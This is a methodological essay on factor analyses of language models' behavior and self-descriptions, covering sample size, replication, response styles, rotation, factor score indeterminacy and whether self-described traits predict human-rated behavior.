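The functional features in Zhao and colleagues come close to these favorable conditions, with two factors, 31 features and an average communality of .78. Contreras is a harder case. Each factor has 10 to 29 items, which helps, but even in the averages a factor probably explains only about half of the variance in its own items, and the pool contains 140 items that don't clearly belong to any factor. By the standards of MacCallum and colleagues, 25 language models are far too few to expect accurate loadings.

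The extraction method also affects whether a weak factor is found. Briggs and MacCallum (2003) compared maximum likelihood with ordinary least squares on simulated data containing both strong and weak factors. With moderate amounts of error, maximum likelihood often missed weak factors that least squares recovered. Maximum likelihood gives more weight to the correlations of items with high communalities, so it can fit the strong factors better and a weak one worse. Contreras and Zhao et al. both used forms of least squares, which was a good choice for detecting weak factors.

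### Replication in new runs and in new language models

Researchers judge whether a factor has recurred by its congruence, the cosine between two sets of loadings a and b:

Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² × Σbᵢ²)

By convention, a congruence of .95 or more means that two factors are the same, and .85 to .94 means that they are similar. Contreras extracted five factors from runs 1 to 15 and again from runs 16 to 30, and the congruence was at least .957 for each factor.

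This shows that run noise didn't create the factors, but both halves contain the same 25 language models. If GPT-5.4 Nano happens to combine two unrelated habits, it combines them in every run, and the resulting correlation appears in both halves. Accidental factors would therefore largely recur too.

Replication in other language models is a much harder test. If we estimate a factor with a true eigenvalue of 10 in two independent groups of 25 language models, each estimate has a cosine of .65 with the true factor. The errors of the two estimates are unrelated, so the expected congruence between them is about .65² = .43. For the expected congruence to reach .95, a factor that affects all 240 items equally would have to explain more than 40% of their variance. The .957 doesn't measure how well the factors would replicate in other language models.

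Contreras came closest to this test by leaving out each of the 17 developers in turn and repeating the factor analysis. Before calculating congruence, Contreras rotated each new solution toward the original, so that an arbitrary change of axes wouldn't count as a difference. In 13 of the 17 analyses, all five factors had a congruence of at least .90. The lowest values were .867 for boldness without Moonshot AI, .839 for boldness without Google, .806 for guardedness without Anthropic, and .611 for verbosity without OpenAI. In every analysis, at least 90 of the 100 kept items stayed with their original factor.

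The result for verbosity may depend on a single language model. GPT-5.4 Nano scores 3.72 standard deviations below the average, and this one score accounts for 58% of the variance across all 25 language models. OpenAI's other three language models score close to the average, between 0.31 and 0.36. Leaving out only GPT-5.4 Nano would show whether the factor depends on OpenAI's language models in general or on this one. Guardedness has a similar but milder problem, since Anthropic's three language models account for 46% of the variance in its scores.

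Even the high values in this test are limited evidence, because each analysis shares at least 21 of its language models with the original. Splitting the 25 into two separate groups would avoid the overlap, but the groups would be too small. For a factor with a true eigenvalue of 10, the expected congruence would be only about .24, so a failure would be weak evidence against the factor, and a convincing test needs new language models.

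The other two studies also test replication across something other than language models. Zhao and colleagues left out one kind of task at a time and repeated the whole procedure, including feature screening. Both functional factors reappeared every time, with a congruence of at least .97. The Absolutist factor's congruence fell to .76 without science tasks and .61 without software engineering tasks, and the factor had no counterpart without dialogue tasks. Plisiecki and colleagues resampled the 45 questionnaires 1,000 times to obtain intervals for the scores on the first component, but kept the same 50 language models. These results support generalizing to other tasks and questionnaires, but not to other language models.

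### The effective number of language models

All the calculations so far treat each language model as an independent observation. But language models from the same developer often share training data and methods, and some are smaller or newer versions of others. Contreras acknowledges that this makes the effective sample smaller than 25.

A simple formula gives an idea of how much smaller:

effective number = N² / Σrᵢⱼ²

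Here rᵢⱼ is the correlation between language models i and j across items that have no factor in common. The sum covers all pairs in both orders, plus each language model with itself. If all the correlations between different language models are zero, the effective number is N. If the table contains five exact copies of each language model and the other correlations are zero, the effective number is N/5.

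Suppose that language models from the same developer correlate at .5 and models from different developers don't correlate. The effective number of models in Contreras then falls from 25 to about 20. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the 78 models with published scores come from only 11 developers, including 18 from OpenAI and 14 from Anthropic, so their effective number would be about 23. The larger study would then have hardly any advantage over Contreras.

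Large families of similar language models also raise the chance baseline directly. Under the same assumption, the resemblance among OpenAI's 18 language models alone would produce a component that explains roughly 12% of the variance in otherwise unrelated linguistic features. The planful and deliberate factors would still be well above that baseline, but the absolutist factor would not.

The assumed correlation of .5 is only an illustration, and the real values vary. The seven language models from Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.7 in Zhao and colleagues all score between −1.54 and −0.94 on the responsible factor, so they are not seven independent observations of that trait. But GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro, both from OpenAI, score 1.42 and −10.34 on the first component in Plisiecki and colleagues. Models from different companies can also be similar. In Contreras, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.5 have nearly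 the same profile on the five factors, with correlations of .87 to .93.

Researchers can't determine the effective number of language models from the table alone, because two models may give similar answers either through shared training or by independently having similar positions on a real factor. Information about how developers built the models would help distinguish these explanations. Without it, researchers can at least include only a few models per developer, or check whether a factor remains when they keep only one from each.

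## What can produce a factor besides a trait

A factor that explains more variance than chance would, and recurs in new language models, can still have many causes. The analysis starts from correlations among items, so anything that makes scores on the same items rise and fall together gives the same loadings. A behavioral trait can do this, but so can a habitual way of answering, a developer's training methods or the general progress of AI. The size of the factor doesn't distinguish these causes, because each can have a large or a small effect.

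### Response styles and social desirability

The first component that Plisiecki and colleagues found explains 47.1% of the variance in the questionnaire scores and correlates beyond ±.50 with 32 of the 45. No questionnaire was meant to measure this component, so they had to work out its meaning afterward.

The researchers first examined the wording of the items and found that statements about bodily symptoms and emotional distress tended to correlate positively with the component, but wording explained only 6.9% of the variance in these correlations. They then used the prompt that instructs a language model to answer as a typical person. If models' answers to "I care about what I am feeling" differ because some models won't claim to have feelings, the answers should differ less when every model describes a typical person. They weighted each item by how much these differences shrank, and the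 resulting score correlates with the component at .86. Both scores come from the same neutral answers, which probably accounts for some of the correlation.

Finally, three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis rated 300 items on six properties, including whether a statement concerns inner life and how favorably it portrays someone who agrees with it. With all six ratings in one regression, items about inner life correlated more positively with the component (a standardized coefficient of .23) and socially desirable items more negatively (−.41). Together, the six ratings explained 22.1% of the variance in the item–component correlations, which is variance between items, not between language models. Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that the component partly reflects a readiness to claim experience and partly socially desirable answering.

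A simpler response style might produce both results. Suppose some language models answer near the middle of every scale, while others firmly reject statements about despair and firmly endorse flattering ones. The first group would then seem more willing to claim experience and less concerned with looking good. Researchers could use the released answers to check whether the component correlates with the number of middle answers each model gives.

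General ability could also produce the component. GPT-5.4-Pro has the lowest score on it, and the small Command-R7B has the highest. Gemini-2.5-Pro scores −7.54, compared with 5.52 for the cheaper Gemini-2.5-Flash. Contreras cites earlier work in which more capable models gave more socially desirable answers. Correlating the component with a measure of ability would test this explanation directly.

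The 22.1% may also be too low because of how one questionnaire numbers its answers. Seven of the ten items with the strongest negative correlations with the component come from the BIS/BAS scales, including "Criticism or scolding hurts me quite a bit." These scales usually use 1 for "very true for me" and 4 for "very false for me." If the researchers kept this numbering, language models with high scores on the component tended to agree with the item, and its negative correlation is misleading.

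One of the 45 questionnaires shows that items can form factors without describing any trait. Its eight statements concern "gavagai", a word with no meaning. The questionnaire was introduced in the article "A valid and reliable measure of nothing". The language models' answers still yielded two factors. The first explained 27.9% of the item variance, close to the median of 30.4% for all the questionnaires. The models may have read some meaning into the word, or their answering habits may have produced the factors.

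Reversed items can expose a habit of agreeing, as Meyer and colleagues showed. Contreras gives another example from the Big Five Inventory, a personality questionnaire for people. The items on which agreement indicates extraversion had a Cronbach's alpha of .932. Adding the reversed extraversion items lowered it to .167.

About half of Contreras's own 240 statements are reversed, but the boldness and verbosity factors kept few items with negative loadings. A general habit of agreeing would therefore raise scores on both and make them correlate positively. They correlate at −.12, so this habit is unlikely to be their main source, although a real opposition between boldness and verbosity could hide some of the habit's effect.

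Reversed items are less useful against social desirability, because a language model biased toward answers that make it look helpful can agree with "I adapt to the user" and disagree with its opposite. This may matter for responsiveness, which draws on 11 of the 12 candidate behaviors and which Contreras calls a broad "good assistant" factor. It would help to collect human ratings of how flattering each statement is, as Plisiecki and colleagues did, or to ask language models to choose between equally flattering statements.

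### Item format and missing reasoning

Contreras's factors could also be specific to self-rated statements, since scores from these statements had an average correlation of only −.067 with scores from the scenarios. This is an average of 12 correlations, each with a standard error of about .20 in a sample of 25 language models. If the 12 were independent, their average would have a standard error of about .06, so even moderate agreement between the two formats would be very unlikely to produce an average this low by chance. Unreliable scenario scores could produce one despite such agreement, since each score is based on only five scenarios. Contreras instead concludes that the two formats engage different response processes.

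Campbell and Fiske proposed a general check in 1959 for whether scores reflect a trait or the method used to measure it. Researchers measure several traits with several methods, and scores for the same trait from different methods should correlate more than scores for different traits from the same method. A factor analysis of statements and scenarios together would give similar information. Items in both formats should load on a behavioral trait, whereas items in only one format would load on a format factor.

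Records of behavior can have a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues looked for planning and analysis in all the text that an agent produced, including its reasoning. But some developers, including OpenAI and Google, have not shown outside users the full reasoning of their reasoning models. A plan that an agent made in the hidden reasoning would be missing from a public trajectory.

Differences in how much of a model's reasoning is visible could affect both functional factors, planful and deliberate. Almost every OpenAI model scores below zero on planful, and GPT-5.1, o3 and o4-Mini score lowest. On deliberate, Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-5-Nano and GPT-5-Mini score lowest. The highest scores on deliberate are from models by Moonshot AI, Meta and MiniMax, which have often released their models for anyone to run. Recalculating the features from messages and tool calls alone would show how much the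 factors depend on visible reasoning.

### Developers, ability and release date

Epoch AI found a second component in its benchmark scores that was borderline significant in a parallel analysis. It has positive weights for agentic benchmarks, such as The Agent Company and OSWorld, and negative weights for vision and advanced mathematics benchmarks. The analyst first described the component by these abilities, but a colleague looked at the results and said, "it's Claude". The five highest scores on the component all belong to Claude models and the five lowest to OpenAI models, so Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness".

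The two descriptions suggest different causes. If agentic skill conflicts with vision and mathematics, the same opposition should appear among the language models of a single developer, but it may not appear there if Anthropic simply gave priority to agentic coding. Subtracting each developer's average from its language models' scores and repeating the analysis would help distinguish these causes. Epoch AI's method of filling in missing scores may also exaggerate the pattern, because it estimated each missing score from the most similar language models, which often come from the same developer.

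Release date can make items correlate in the same way. Suppose two behaviors are unrelated among language models of the same age, but both have become more common over time, and each correlates with release date at .6. Across all models, the two behaviors will correlate at .6 × .6 = .36. A factor analysis could then combine them into one dimension, even if developers changed them for separate reasons.

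Zhao and colleagues correlated each of their factors with release date and with task success. The last column squares the correlation with release date.

| Factor | Correlation with task success | Correlation with release date | Variance in scores associated with release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | .38 | .42 | 18% |
| Deliberate | .06 | −.24 | 6% |
| Talkative | .00 | −.36 | 13% |
| Responsible | −.31 | −.68 | 46% |
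| Energetic | −.20 | −.53 | 28% |
| Absolutist | −.11 | −.06 | less than 1% |

A linear trend over time could therefore account for much of the responsible factor, but little of the deliberate or absolutist factors. Removing the trend from every feature before the factor analysis would show whether the responsible factor's features, such as "we", "please" and "thanks", still vary together.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that planfulness "directly aids task success", but the correlation of .38 doesn't establish this. More capable language models might both plan more and succeed more often, without the planning causing the success. The tasks also differ between language models, and the success rates are not adjusted for task difficulty.

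Ability is a likely source of a common factor because benchmark scores are strongly correlated. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one component explained 90% of the variance in five benchmarks across 19 language models. Krakauer points out that early models did badly at everything and later ones did well, so progress alone makes the scores correlate. Overlapping training data could also do this. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median correlation of .73 between benchmarks and likewise warns that correlations tend to be higher when the models span a wide range of release dates.

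Restricting the analysis to a narrower range of dates is a natural check, but it leaves few language models. On four benchmarks, Krakauer's first component explained 92% of the variance among eight language models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among four from September 2024 onward. Krakauer sees signs of specialization in the decline but cautions that four language models are too few to confirm it. With only four language models, the first component would explain about 60% of the variance even if the four benchmarks were unrelated.

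Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, so Epoch AI suggests testing language models on an unusual task that developers haven't prepared them for, since only a deep ability should carry over. It considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world.

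### Human factors that fail to appear

Researchers can't settle what a factor means in a language model by using a questionnaire whose factors are known in people. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, gave two personality questionnaires to 365 people, and about 400 times to each of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which made a factor analysis impossible. On the questionnaire about dark traits, such as sadistic cruelty, the other two models' answers lacked the correlations a factor analysis needs.

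The other questionnaire measures six broad traits. The expected six factors fit the people's answers only moderately well, and the same analysis gave no usable solution for either language model. A search for other factors found seven in the people's answers, which mostly grouped the items as expected. It found five for GPT-3.5 Turbo and seven for GPT-4, but these grouped the items differently. Münker (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation*, similarly found that none of six language models reproduced the four constructs of a humor questionnaire.

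The rows in Peereboom and colleagues are repeated answers from the same language model, so their factors describe variation between runs. A dimension that distinguishes GPT-4 from other language models could be constant across GPT-4's runs, in which case it would not appear in this analysis. Their results therefore don't rule out factors like those in Contreras, but they do show that a factor in language models can't be named solely from what its items usually mean in people.

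### Many small causes can look like one

A single factor can appear even when no cause affects all the items. Godfrey Thomson showed this in 1916, in response to Spearman's theory of general intelligence. He supposed that each test draws on many small, independent abilities, and that different tests share some of them.

A small example has four items and six independent influences, labeled a to f, with equal variance. Each item is the sum of three influences.

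| Item | Influences | Shared with item 1 | Shared with item 2 | Shared with item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c | | | |
| 2 | a, d, e | a | | |
| 3 | b, d, f | b | d | |
| 4 | c, e, f | c | e | f |

Suppose each of four items is the sum of three independent influences with equal variance and no noise, and each pair of items shares exactly one influence. Every correlation between items is then 1/3. One factor with a loading of .58 on each item reproduces all six correlations exactly and explains 33% of the variance, even though no influence affects more than two items. The factor model assigns the other 67% to the unique parts of the items, although every influence is shared.

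The factor still has a limited meaning. Adding the four items counts each of the six influences twice, so the sum measures their total. It would be a reasonable index of a language model's overall level on these influences, but developers who wanted to change it would have no single thing to adjust.

In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), Shalizi constructs a much larger version with 2,766 independent abilities. He also shows that positive correlations guarantee a general factor, whatever produced them. In simulations with five variables and random correlations between 0 and 1, one factor explained 47% of the variance on average. With correlations between 0 and 0.5, it still explained 29%.

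Correlations alone can't distinguish Thomson's explanation from a common cause. In *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), Shalizi suggests looking at the scores without noise. If one factor explained everything except noise, these scores would lie on a line, whereas many abilities would spread them in more directions. Repeated runs can remove most of the noise from language models' scores. But stable specific variance would also move the scores off the line, so the test can count only against a model with one factor plus noise, not against a common cause in general.

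Better-chosen items can help show whether a factor reflects a single trait. Noahpinion (2013) describes two uncorrelated abilities that both contribute to almost every test. Those tests correlate positively, which suggests one general ability. A test of only the first ability would not correlate with a test of only the second, but one such pair could easily be mistaken for a statistical accident. A researcher needs many pure tests of each ability, and these are hard to construct.

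### Abilities that reinforce each other

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a further explanation in 2006, called mutualism. Abilities start out unrelated, but each one helps the others grow, as a larger vocabulary might help a child to reason and better reasoning might help the child to learn words. When growth ends, the level of ability i is

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Here Kᵢ is the level that ability i would reach by itself, and Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability j helps it. The sum covers all the other abilities. Suppose four abilities have independent, equally variable K values, and every M is .12. The final levels then correlate at .34, and one factor explains 34% of the variance. This is almost the same result as in the example of Thomson's theory, although the process is entirely different.

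Something similar could happen during training if learning to program also helps a language model learn mathematics. It could also happen within one agent's trajectory. An agent that writes down a plan can check its progress against the plan, so planning may lead to more evaluation, which may lead to more planning.

*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* reviews the objections to these theories. After a century of research, there is still no consensus on what general intelligence is or how it operates in the brain. Jensen and Eysenck objected to Thomson's theory on the grounds that some very narrow tests, which should draw on few abilities, are strongly related to the general factor. Another objection is that some closely related tests, such as repeating digits forward and backward, often correlate only modestly. The review allows that a common cause, overlapping abilities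 and mutualism may all contribute.

### Slight correlations among almost everything

The psychologist Paul Meehl argued that almost any two characteristics of people correlate slightly, for many small and usually uninteresting reasons. He called this the crud factor. In 1990, he described data on 15 variables, such as number of siblings and religious preference, for 57,000 high school students. All 105 pairs of variables had statistically significant relationships.

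With many items, even very weak correlations can produce a factor that meets the usual standards. If 240 items all correlate at .05, one factor explains 5% of the variance, as much as the boldness factor in Contreras, and the sum of the items has a Cronbach's alpha of .93. With enough language models, the factor would also pass parallel analysis and recur in new data.

This doesn't explain the boldness factor, because every item on it loads at least .40, compared with .22 in this example. But it shows that a factor can be highly reliable and replicate without being important. Correlations among a few dozen randomly chosen behaviors would provide a useful baseline for how strongly unrelated behaviors usually correlate.

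### Rotation and the names of factors

The analyst's choice of axes affects how many factors seem large and what they seem to mean, even when the causes are the same. Suppose three items measure how much detail a language model gives and three others measure how warmly it writes. The table shows the loadings on two uncorrelated factors before and after a 45-degree rotation.

| | Factor 1 before | Factor 2 before | Factor 1 after | Factor 2 after | Communality |
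|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each detail item | .60 | .40 | .71 | .14 | .52 |
| Each warmth item | .60 | −.40 | .14 | .71 | .52 |
| Share of variance | 36% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 52% in total |

Before rotation, a researcher might call the first factor "expressiveness" and the second "detail versus warmth". After rotation, the natural names are "detail" and "warmth", and neither factor dominates. An item's two loadings are its coordinates on the factor axes. Rotating the axes changes these coordinates but not the item's distance from the origin. The item's communality is the square of that distance, so the total share stays at 52%.

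Rotation replaces the loadings Λ with ΛT, where T is a rotation matrix and TT′ is the identity matrix. The reproduced correlations then depend on ΛTT′Λ′, which equals ΛΛ′, so rotation doesn't change them. Researchers therefore can't tell from the data which set of factors corresponds to real causes.

In Plisiecki and colleagues, the first unrotated component explains 47.1% of the variance and the second explains 12.0%. Rotating the two by 45 degrees would give two dimensions that explain 29.6% each, so the same answers would be reported without a single dominant dimension.

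Rotation can also hide a response style. If a habit of agreeing raised the scores on all six items in the example, it would appear in the first factor before rotation, where a researcher might notice it. Rotation would then split it between "detail" and "warmth", and both would look like ordinary traits.

### Cause, summary or reified statistic

Researchers can disagree about what a factor is. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden took the strictest position in *The Concept of Validity* (2004), arguing that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Peereboom and colleagues apply the same standard to language models. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* distinguishes reflective factors, which cause the scores, from formative factors, which result from them.

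Researchers routinely average items to cancel errors, discard items that measure poorly and correct correlations for unreliability. The case for this position is that these steps make little sense unless the items are imperfect signs of something that exists apart from them. On this view, a low share of explained variance is no objection, because a real cause can have a weak effect on every item, much as a mild infection may have only a slight effect on each of many symptoms.

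The main reply is that a good fit can't establish a common cause, because the processes described by Thomson's theory and mutualism can produce the same correlations. A poor fit can still count against a common cause, and the comparative fit index for Contreras's 100 items is only .646, even though the analysis allowed each item to load on several factors. A perfect fit would be 1, and researchers usually want at least .90. Contreras notes that this index tends to fall when there are many items per factor, and 25 language models are few for such a test. Still, if the five factors are causes, they are probably not the only ones.

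Borsboom and colleagues cautioned in 2003 that a factor that describes differences between people need not correspond to anything within a single person. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.6 describes itself as much less guarded than most other language models, but this doesn't show that it contains a mechanism for guardedness.

Others treat factors as useful summaries. In *g, a Statistical Myth*, two factors, size and a contrast between sports cars and minivans, describe 83% of the variance in ten attributes of cars. This summary is useful even if "size" doesn't cause a car's weight and wheelbase. Krakauer likewise distinguishes general intelligence as a statistical regularity from general intelligence as a cause. Such regularities can be robust. For example, the general factors from different sets of human ability tests correlate above .95.

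A low explained share is a more serious problem for a summary than for a common cause because a summary, though it needs no causal theory, has to summarize well. Two factors that describe 83% of the variance in a list of attributes can largely replace the list. Five factors that describe 31.2% leave out too much to do that, although some of the missing variance is noise that no summary should preserve. A summary also depends on the rotation and on which items and language models the researcher included.

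Stephen Jay Gould made the most critical case against treating factors as real things in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). As The Ideas Letter's *Reify This* recounts, Spearman and Cyril Burt used factor analysis to look for a single variable behind all cognitive activity, and Gould called this reification, which means treating an abstraction as a thing. He had strong mathematical grounds, because positive correlations guarantee a general factor and rotation can divide it among several others without loss of fit. Calling a factor "intelligence" or "boldness" suggests that someone has discovered a trait, but the calculation can't support that claim.

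But an argument that a factor may be an artifact doesn't show that it is one. Shalizi is as critical of general intelligence as Gould was, but he grants that the mathematical objections only show that one argument for it is invalid and don't refute it. The correlations are facts about the respondents, and they need some explanation even if "intelligence" is the wrong one.

New evidence can help decide between these positions more than further analysis of the same table can. If a second team wrote its own items and found a factor that ranked the language models in the same order, that would at least show that the factor doesn't depend on one list of items. The statements and scenarios in Contreras failed a test of this kind, which weakens both the claim that the factors summarize behavior in general and the claim that they reflect a common cause.

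Evidence about causes has to come from how the correlations arise, or from experiments that change one behavior and measure the others. Plisiecki and colleagues suggest studying open language models that have checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages of training. If mutualism produced the correlations, behaviors that correlate in finished models should be nearly unrelated at early checkpoints and become more correlated as training continues. If a change in the training data or method produced them, those behaviors should shift together soon after the change.

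## Whether a dimension with a small share can predict behavior

A factor that explains little of the variance in single items can still predict behavior well if enough items measure it. Suppose ten items in a pool of 240 load on a factor at .3 and the rest are unrelated to it. The factor explains 9% of the variance in each of the ten items and less than half a percent of the variance in the whole pool. The sum of the ten items still correlates with the factor at .71. With thirty such items, the correlation would be .86.

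### Scores from many weak items

Items that all load on a factor at .3 correlate with each other at .09. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the factor then accounts for .50 of the variance in the sum of ten items and .75 in the sum of thirty. If the rest of each item's variance is error, these proportions are the reliabilities of the sums. If some of it is specific variance, the sums are more reliable, but the extra reliability comes from the specific variance.

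| Items loading at .3 | Proportion of the sum's variance due to the factor | Correlation of the sum with the factor | Correlation of the sum with one new behavior that loads at .3 | Correlation of the sum with a sum of equally many new behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .09 | .30 | .09 | .09 |
| 10 | .50 | .71 | .21 | .50 |
| 30 | .75 | .86 | .26 | .75 |
| 100 | .91 | .95 | .29 | .91 |

The last two columns differ because adding items measures the factor more accurately but doesn't strengthen the factor's effect on any one behavior. Even with a thousand items, a researcher couldn't predict a single new behavior with a correlation above .30, but thirty items are enough to predict a language model's overall level on thirty new behaviors with a correlation of .75.

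With 25 language models and 240 items, such a factor would be too weak to detect even if 30 items loaded on it, so a researcher would have to choose the items for the score by their content.

### Factor scores that the items can't settle

A score can correlate well with a factor and still leave individual language models' positions on that factor uncertain. With ten items, each language model has ten scores, but a one-factor model explains them with eleven unobserved quantities, the factor and a remainder for each item. The ten scores can't determine all eleven. Psychologists call this problem factor score indeterminacy, and Louis Guttman showed in 1955 how severe it can be.

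To see why, split the factor into the best estimate that the items allow and a leftover part, u, that correlates with none of the items. If the factor has a variance of 1, the estimate has a variance of R², its squared correlation with the factor, and u has a variance of 1 − R². Now reverse the sign of u for every language model. The new set of scores has the same variance as the old one and the same correlation with every item, so it satisfies the factor model equally well. The correlation between the two sets is

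R² − (1 − R²) = 2R² − 1

With ten items loading at .3, the lowest possible correlation between two sets of factor scores that fit the data equally well is about 0, so the two sets could be unrelated. The lowest possible correlation rises to .50 with thirty items and .82 with a hundred.

Indeterminacy doesn't prevent prediction, because anyone can calculate the sum of the items and compare it with behavior. It does limit claims about the factor itself. The part of the factor that the items don't determine may be related to some behavior the items don't cover, so the items alone can't show how strongly the factor is related to that behavior.

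The scales in Contreras largely avoid this problem. Their alphas of .930 to .974 imply a lowest possible correlation of roughly .86 to .95, if a single factor accounts for the variance the items share. The scales therefore measure something precisely despite the explained share of 31.2%, but their precision doesn't establish that they measure behavior.

### Small effects that add up

Psychologists have long debated whether a small share of explained variance means that a cause is unimportant. Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, took an example from baseball. Each at bat ends in a hit (1) or no hit (0), and batters differ in how often they get a hit. With a mean batting average of .270 and a standard deviation of .025 between batters, differences in skill explain

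.025² / (.270 × .730) = .003

or about a third of 1% of the variance in single at bats. When Abelson asked psychologists at Yale to guess the figure, the median of 61 answers was 25%.

Differences in skill explain only a third of 1% of the variance in a single at bat, but their effect adds up because a player bats hundreds of times. With the same figures, they explain 24% of the variance in batting averages over 100 at bats and 61% over 500. The effect also adds up across a team, since scoring usually takes several hits close together.

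Abelson limited this argument to effects that accumulate over separate episodes, so he didn't expect it to apply to summary measures of personality traits. In language models, whether a factor's effect accumulates depends on what is repeated. Suppose an item has a communality of .09 and a reliability of .50. Averaging many runs of this item removes the error, but the factor still explains at most .09/.50 = 18% of the variance, because the item's specific variance recurs in every run. Averaging over many different items reduces the specific variance too. A company that sends a language model the same kind of request a million times is in effect repeating one item, so the model's peculiarities on that request may matter more to the company than the model's general traits.

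The type of outcome also limits the share. In an unpublished reply from 1986, the biostatistician James Hanley objected that single yes-or-no outcomes are inherently hard to predict, and that Abelson had not fully appreciated this. Whether a model refuses a request is also a yes-or-no outcome. If language models refuse a request 27% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points between models, even knowing every model's exact refusal rate would explain only 0.3% of the variance in single responses.

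Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, argue that squaring a correlation to get a percentage of variance is misleading. In their example, a player tosses a nickel and a dime and wins the value of each coin that lands heads. The dime is worth twice as much as the nickel, and its correlation with the payoff is also twice as large (.894 versus .447). Squaring the correlations attributes 80% of the variance to the dime and 20% to the nickel, which makes the dime seem four times as important.

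Funder and Ozer recommend comparing a correlation with familiar ones. Antihistamines relieve a runny nose and sneezing with an effect equivalent to a correlation of .11, and height correlates with weight at .44 among American adults. Published effects in social psychology average .21, which is probably too high because journals favor significant results. They also calculated the effects in several classic experiments on the power of situations, including Stanley Milgram's on obedience. These ranged from .36 to .42, about the same as the supposed upper limit for personality traits.

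Taking the square root of a 9% communality gives a loading of .3, which sounds more respectable but doesn't make predictions any better. Predicting an item from a factor with a loading of .3 gives errors only 5% smaller than always guessing the item's average. The five factors in Contreras explain 31.2% of the variance, so using all five to predict a typical item reduces errors by about 17%.

*Genes Mirror Geography within Europe* (Novembre et al., 2008) gives a more extreme example from genetics. It reports a principal component analysis of nearly 200,000 genetic markers from about 1,400 Europeans. The first two components together explained well under 1% of the variance, but plotting people by their scores on them produced a recognizable map of Europe. Each marker is a very weak predictor of where a person comes from, but the errors largely cancel when so many markers are combined. The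 table was also large enough to detect such weak components. If the markers were unrelated, the largest component would explain less than 0.1% of the variance, compared with 7.0% for unrelated items in a table of 25 language models and 240 items.

The map is convincing because the researchers knew where the people came from and could compare the components with geography. Without such a comparison, a small component would have been hard to interpret. Götz and colleagues had used the analogy between genetics and psychology to defend small effects. In their reply, Primbs and colleagues (2022) question the analogy altogether and warn that such arguments could justify calling any small effect important.

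Anyone who claims that an effect accumulates therefore has to show that it does. If one language model refuses 2 percentage points more requests than another, it should produce 20,000 more refusals per million requests. But users may rephrase a refused request and get an answer, or a company may change its system prompt to reduce refusals. The accumulated effect could then be much smaller, and measuring it would require counting what happened in actual use.

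### Dispositions that all language models share

A disposition can strongly affect behavior and still explain none of the variance between language models, if they all have it to the same degree. Abelson points out that major league players are far more skilled than the general population. Skill explains little of the variance among them partly because people without it don't reach the major leagues.

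Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026) describe a tendency of this kind in *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs*. They gave 25 language models everyday situations with two possible courses of action and asked ten people about each situation. All 25 models were overconfident, in that they strongly preferred one action even when the people were almost evenly divided. This could matter more to someone asking a model for advice than any of the differences between models.

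Even the most capable language models varied considerably in which action they preferred. A factor analysis could therefore find a dimension that separates these models by the action they favor, but miss that all of them are too sure of their choice.

### Self-descriptions and rated behavior

To test whether the five factors predict behavior, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user prompts, four for each factor, and sent each one to all 25 language models five times, producing 2,500 responses. A group of 151 people rated 300 of them on all five factors, with a median of 37 ratings per language model. Three language models also rated all the responses except those from their own developers' models.

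People and AI judges largely agreed about which language models showed more of each behavior, with an average correlation of .51. The self-descriptions had an average correlation of only .09 with the human ratings (95% confidence interval −.07 to .18).

| Factor | Explained share | Self-description and human ratings | Highest possible correlation | Corrected correlation | Self-description and AI judges | Human ratings and AI judges |
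|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 8.0% | .18 | .68 | .26 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | 7.8% | −.10 | .55 | −.18 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | 5.5% | −.14 | .78 | −.18 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | 5.0% | .10 | .70 | .14 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | 4.9% | .40 | .56 | .71 | .20 | .53 |

The reliability of the human ratings mainly determines how high the correlations can be, because it ranges from .31 to .62, while the self-descriptions are almost perfectly reliable. After correction for attenuation, the correlations average .15, or about zero without verbosity.

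The ceilings may even be too high. Contreras estimated the reliability of the ratings by repeatedly splitting each language model's ratings into two random halves. Each model's ratings covered only 7 to 19 different responses, so both halves often included ratings of the same response. Anything unusual about that response counted as a stable property of the model. With lower ceilings, the corrected correlations would be farther from zero, but those for deference and guardedness would still have the wrong sign.

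The language models' self-descriptions fail most clearly at predicting how guarded the models appear. The models evidently do differ in this, because guardedness has the most reliable human ratings and the highest agreement between people and AI judges. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it 1.92 standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as 1.98 standard deviations below average, but people rated it slightly above average.

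The low explained share doesn't account for these failures. The factor with the largest share, responsiveness, hardly predicts human ratings, while the one with the smallest share, verbosity, predicts them best. All five scales are also precise enough to predict behavior, but they lack validity, meaning that their scores don't reflect the behavior the factors are named after.

Even the correlation of .40 for verbosity is uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from −.18 to .70, and the correlation falls to .20 when Contreras leaves out one of the developers. GPT-5.4 Nano, the outlier in self-described verbosity, could account for much of the correlation. If people rated it two standard deviations below average, it alone would contribute about .3. However, verbosity was the only factor with a reliably positive correlation within single prompts, averaging .22 and positive for 13 of the 20.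 Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of .40 would take about 50 language models.

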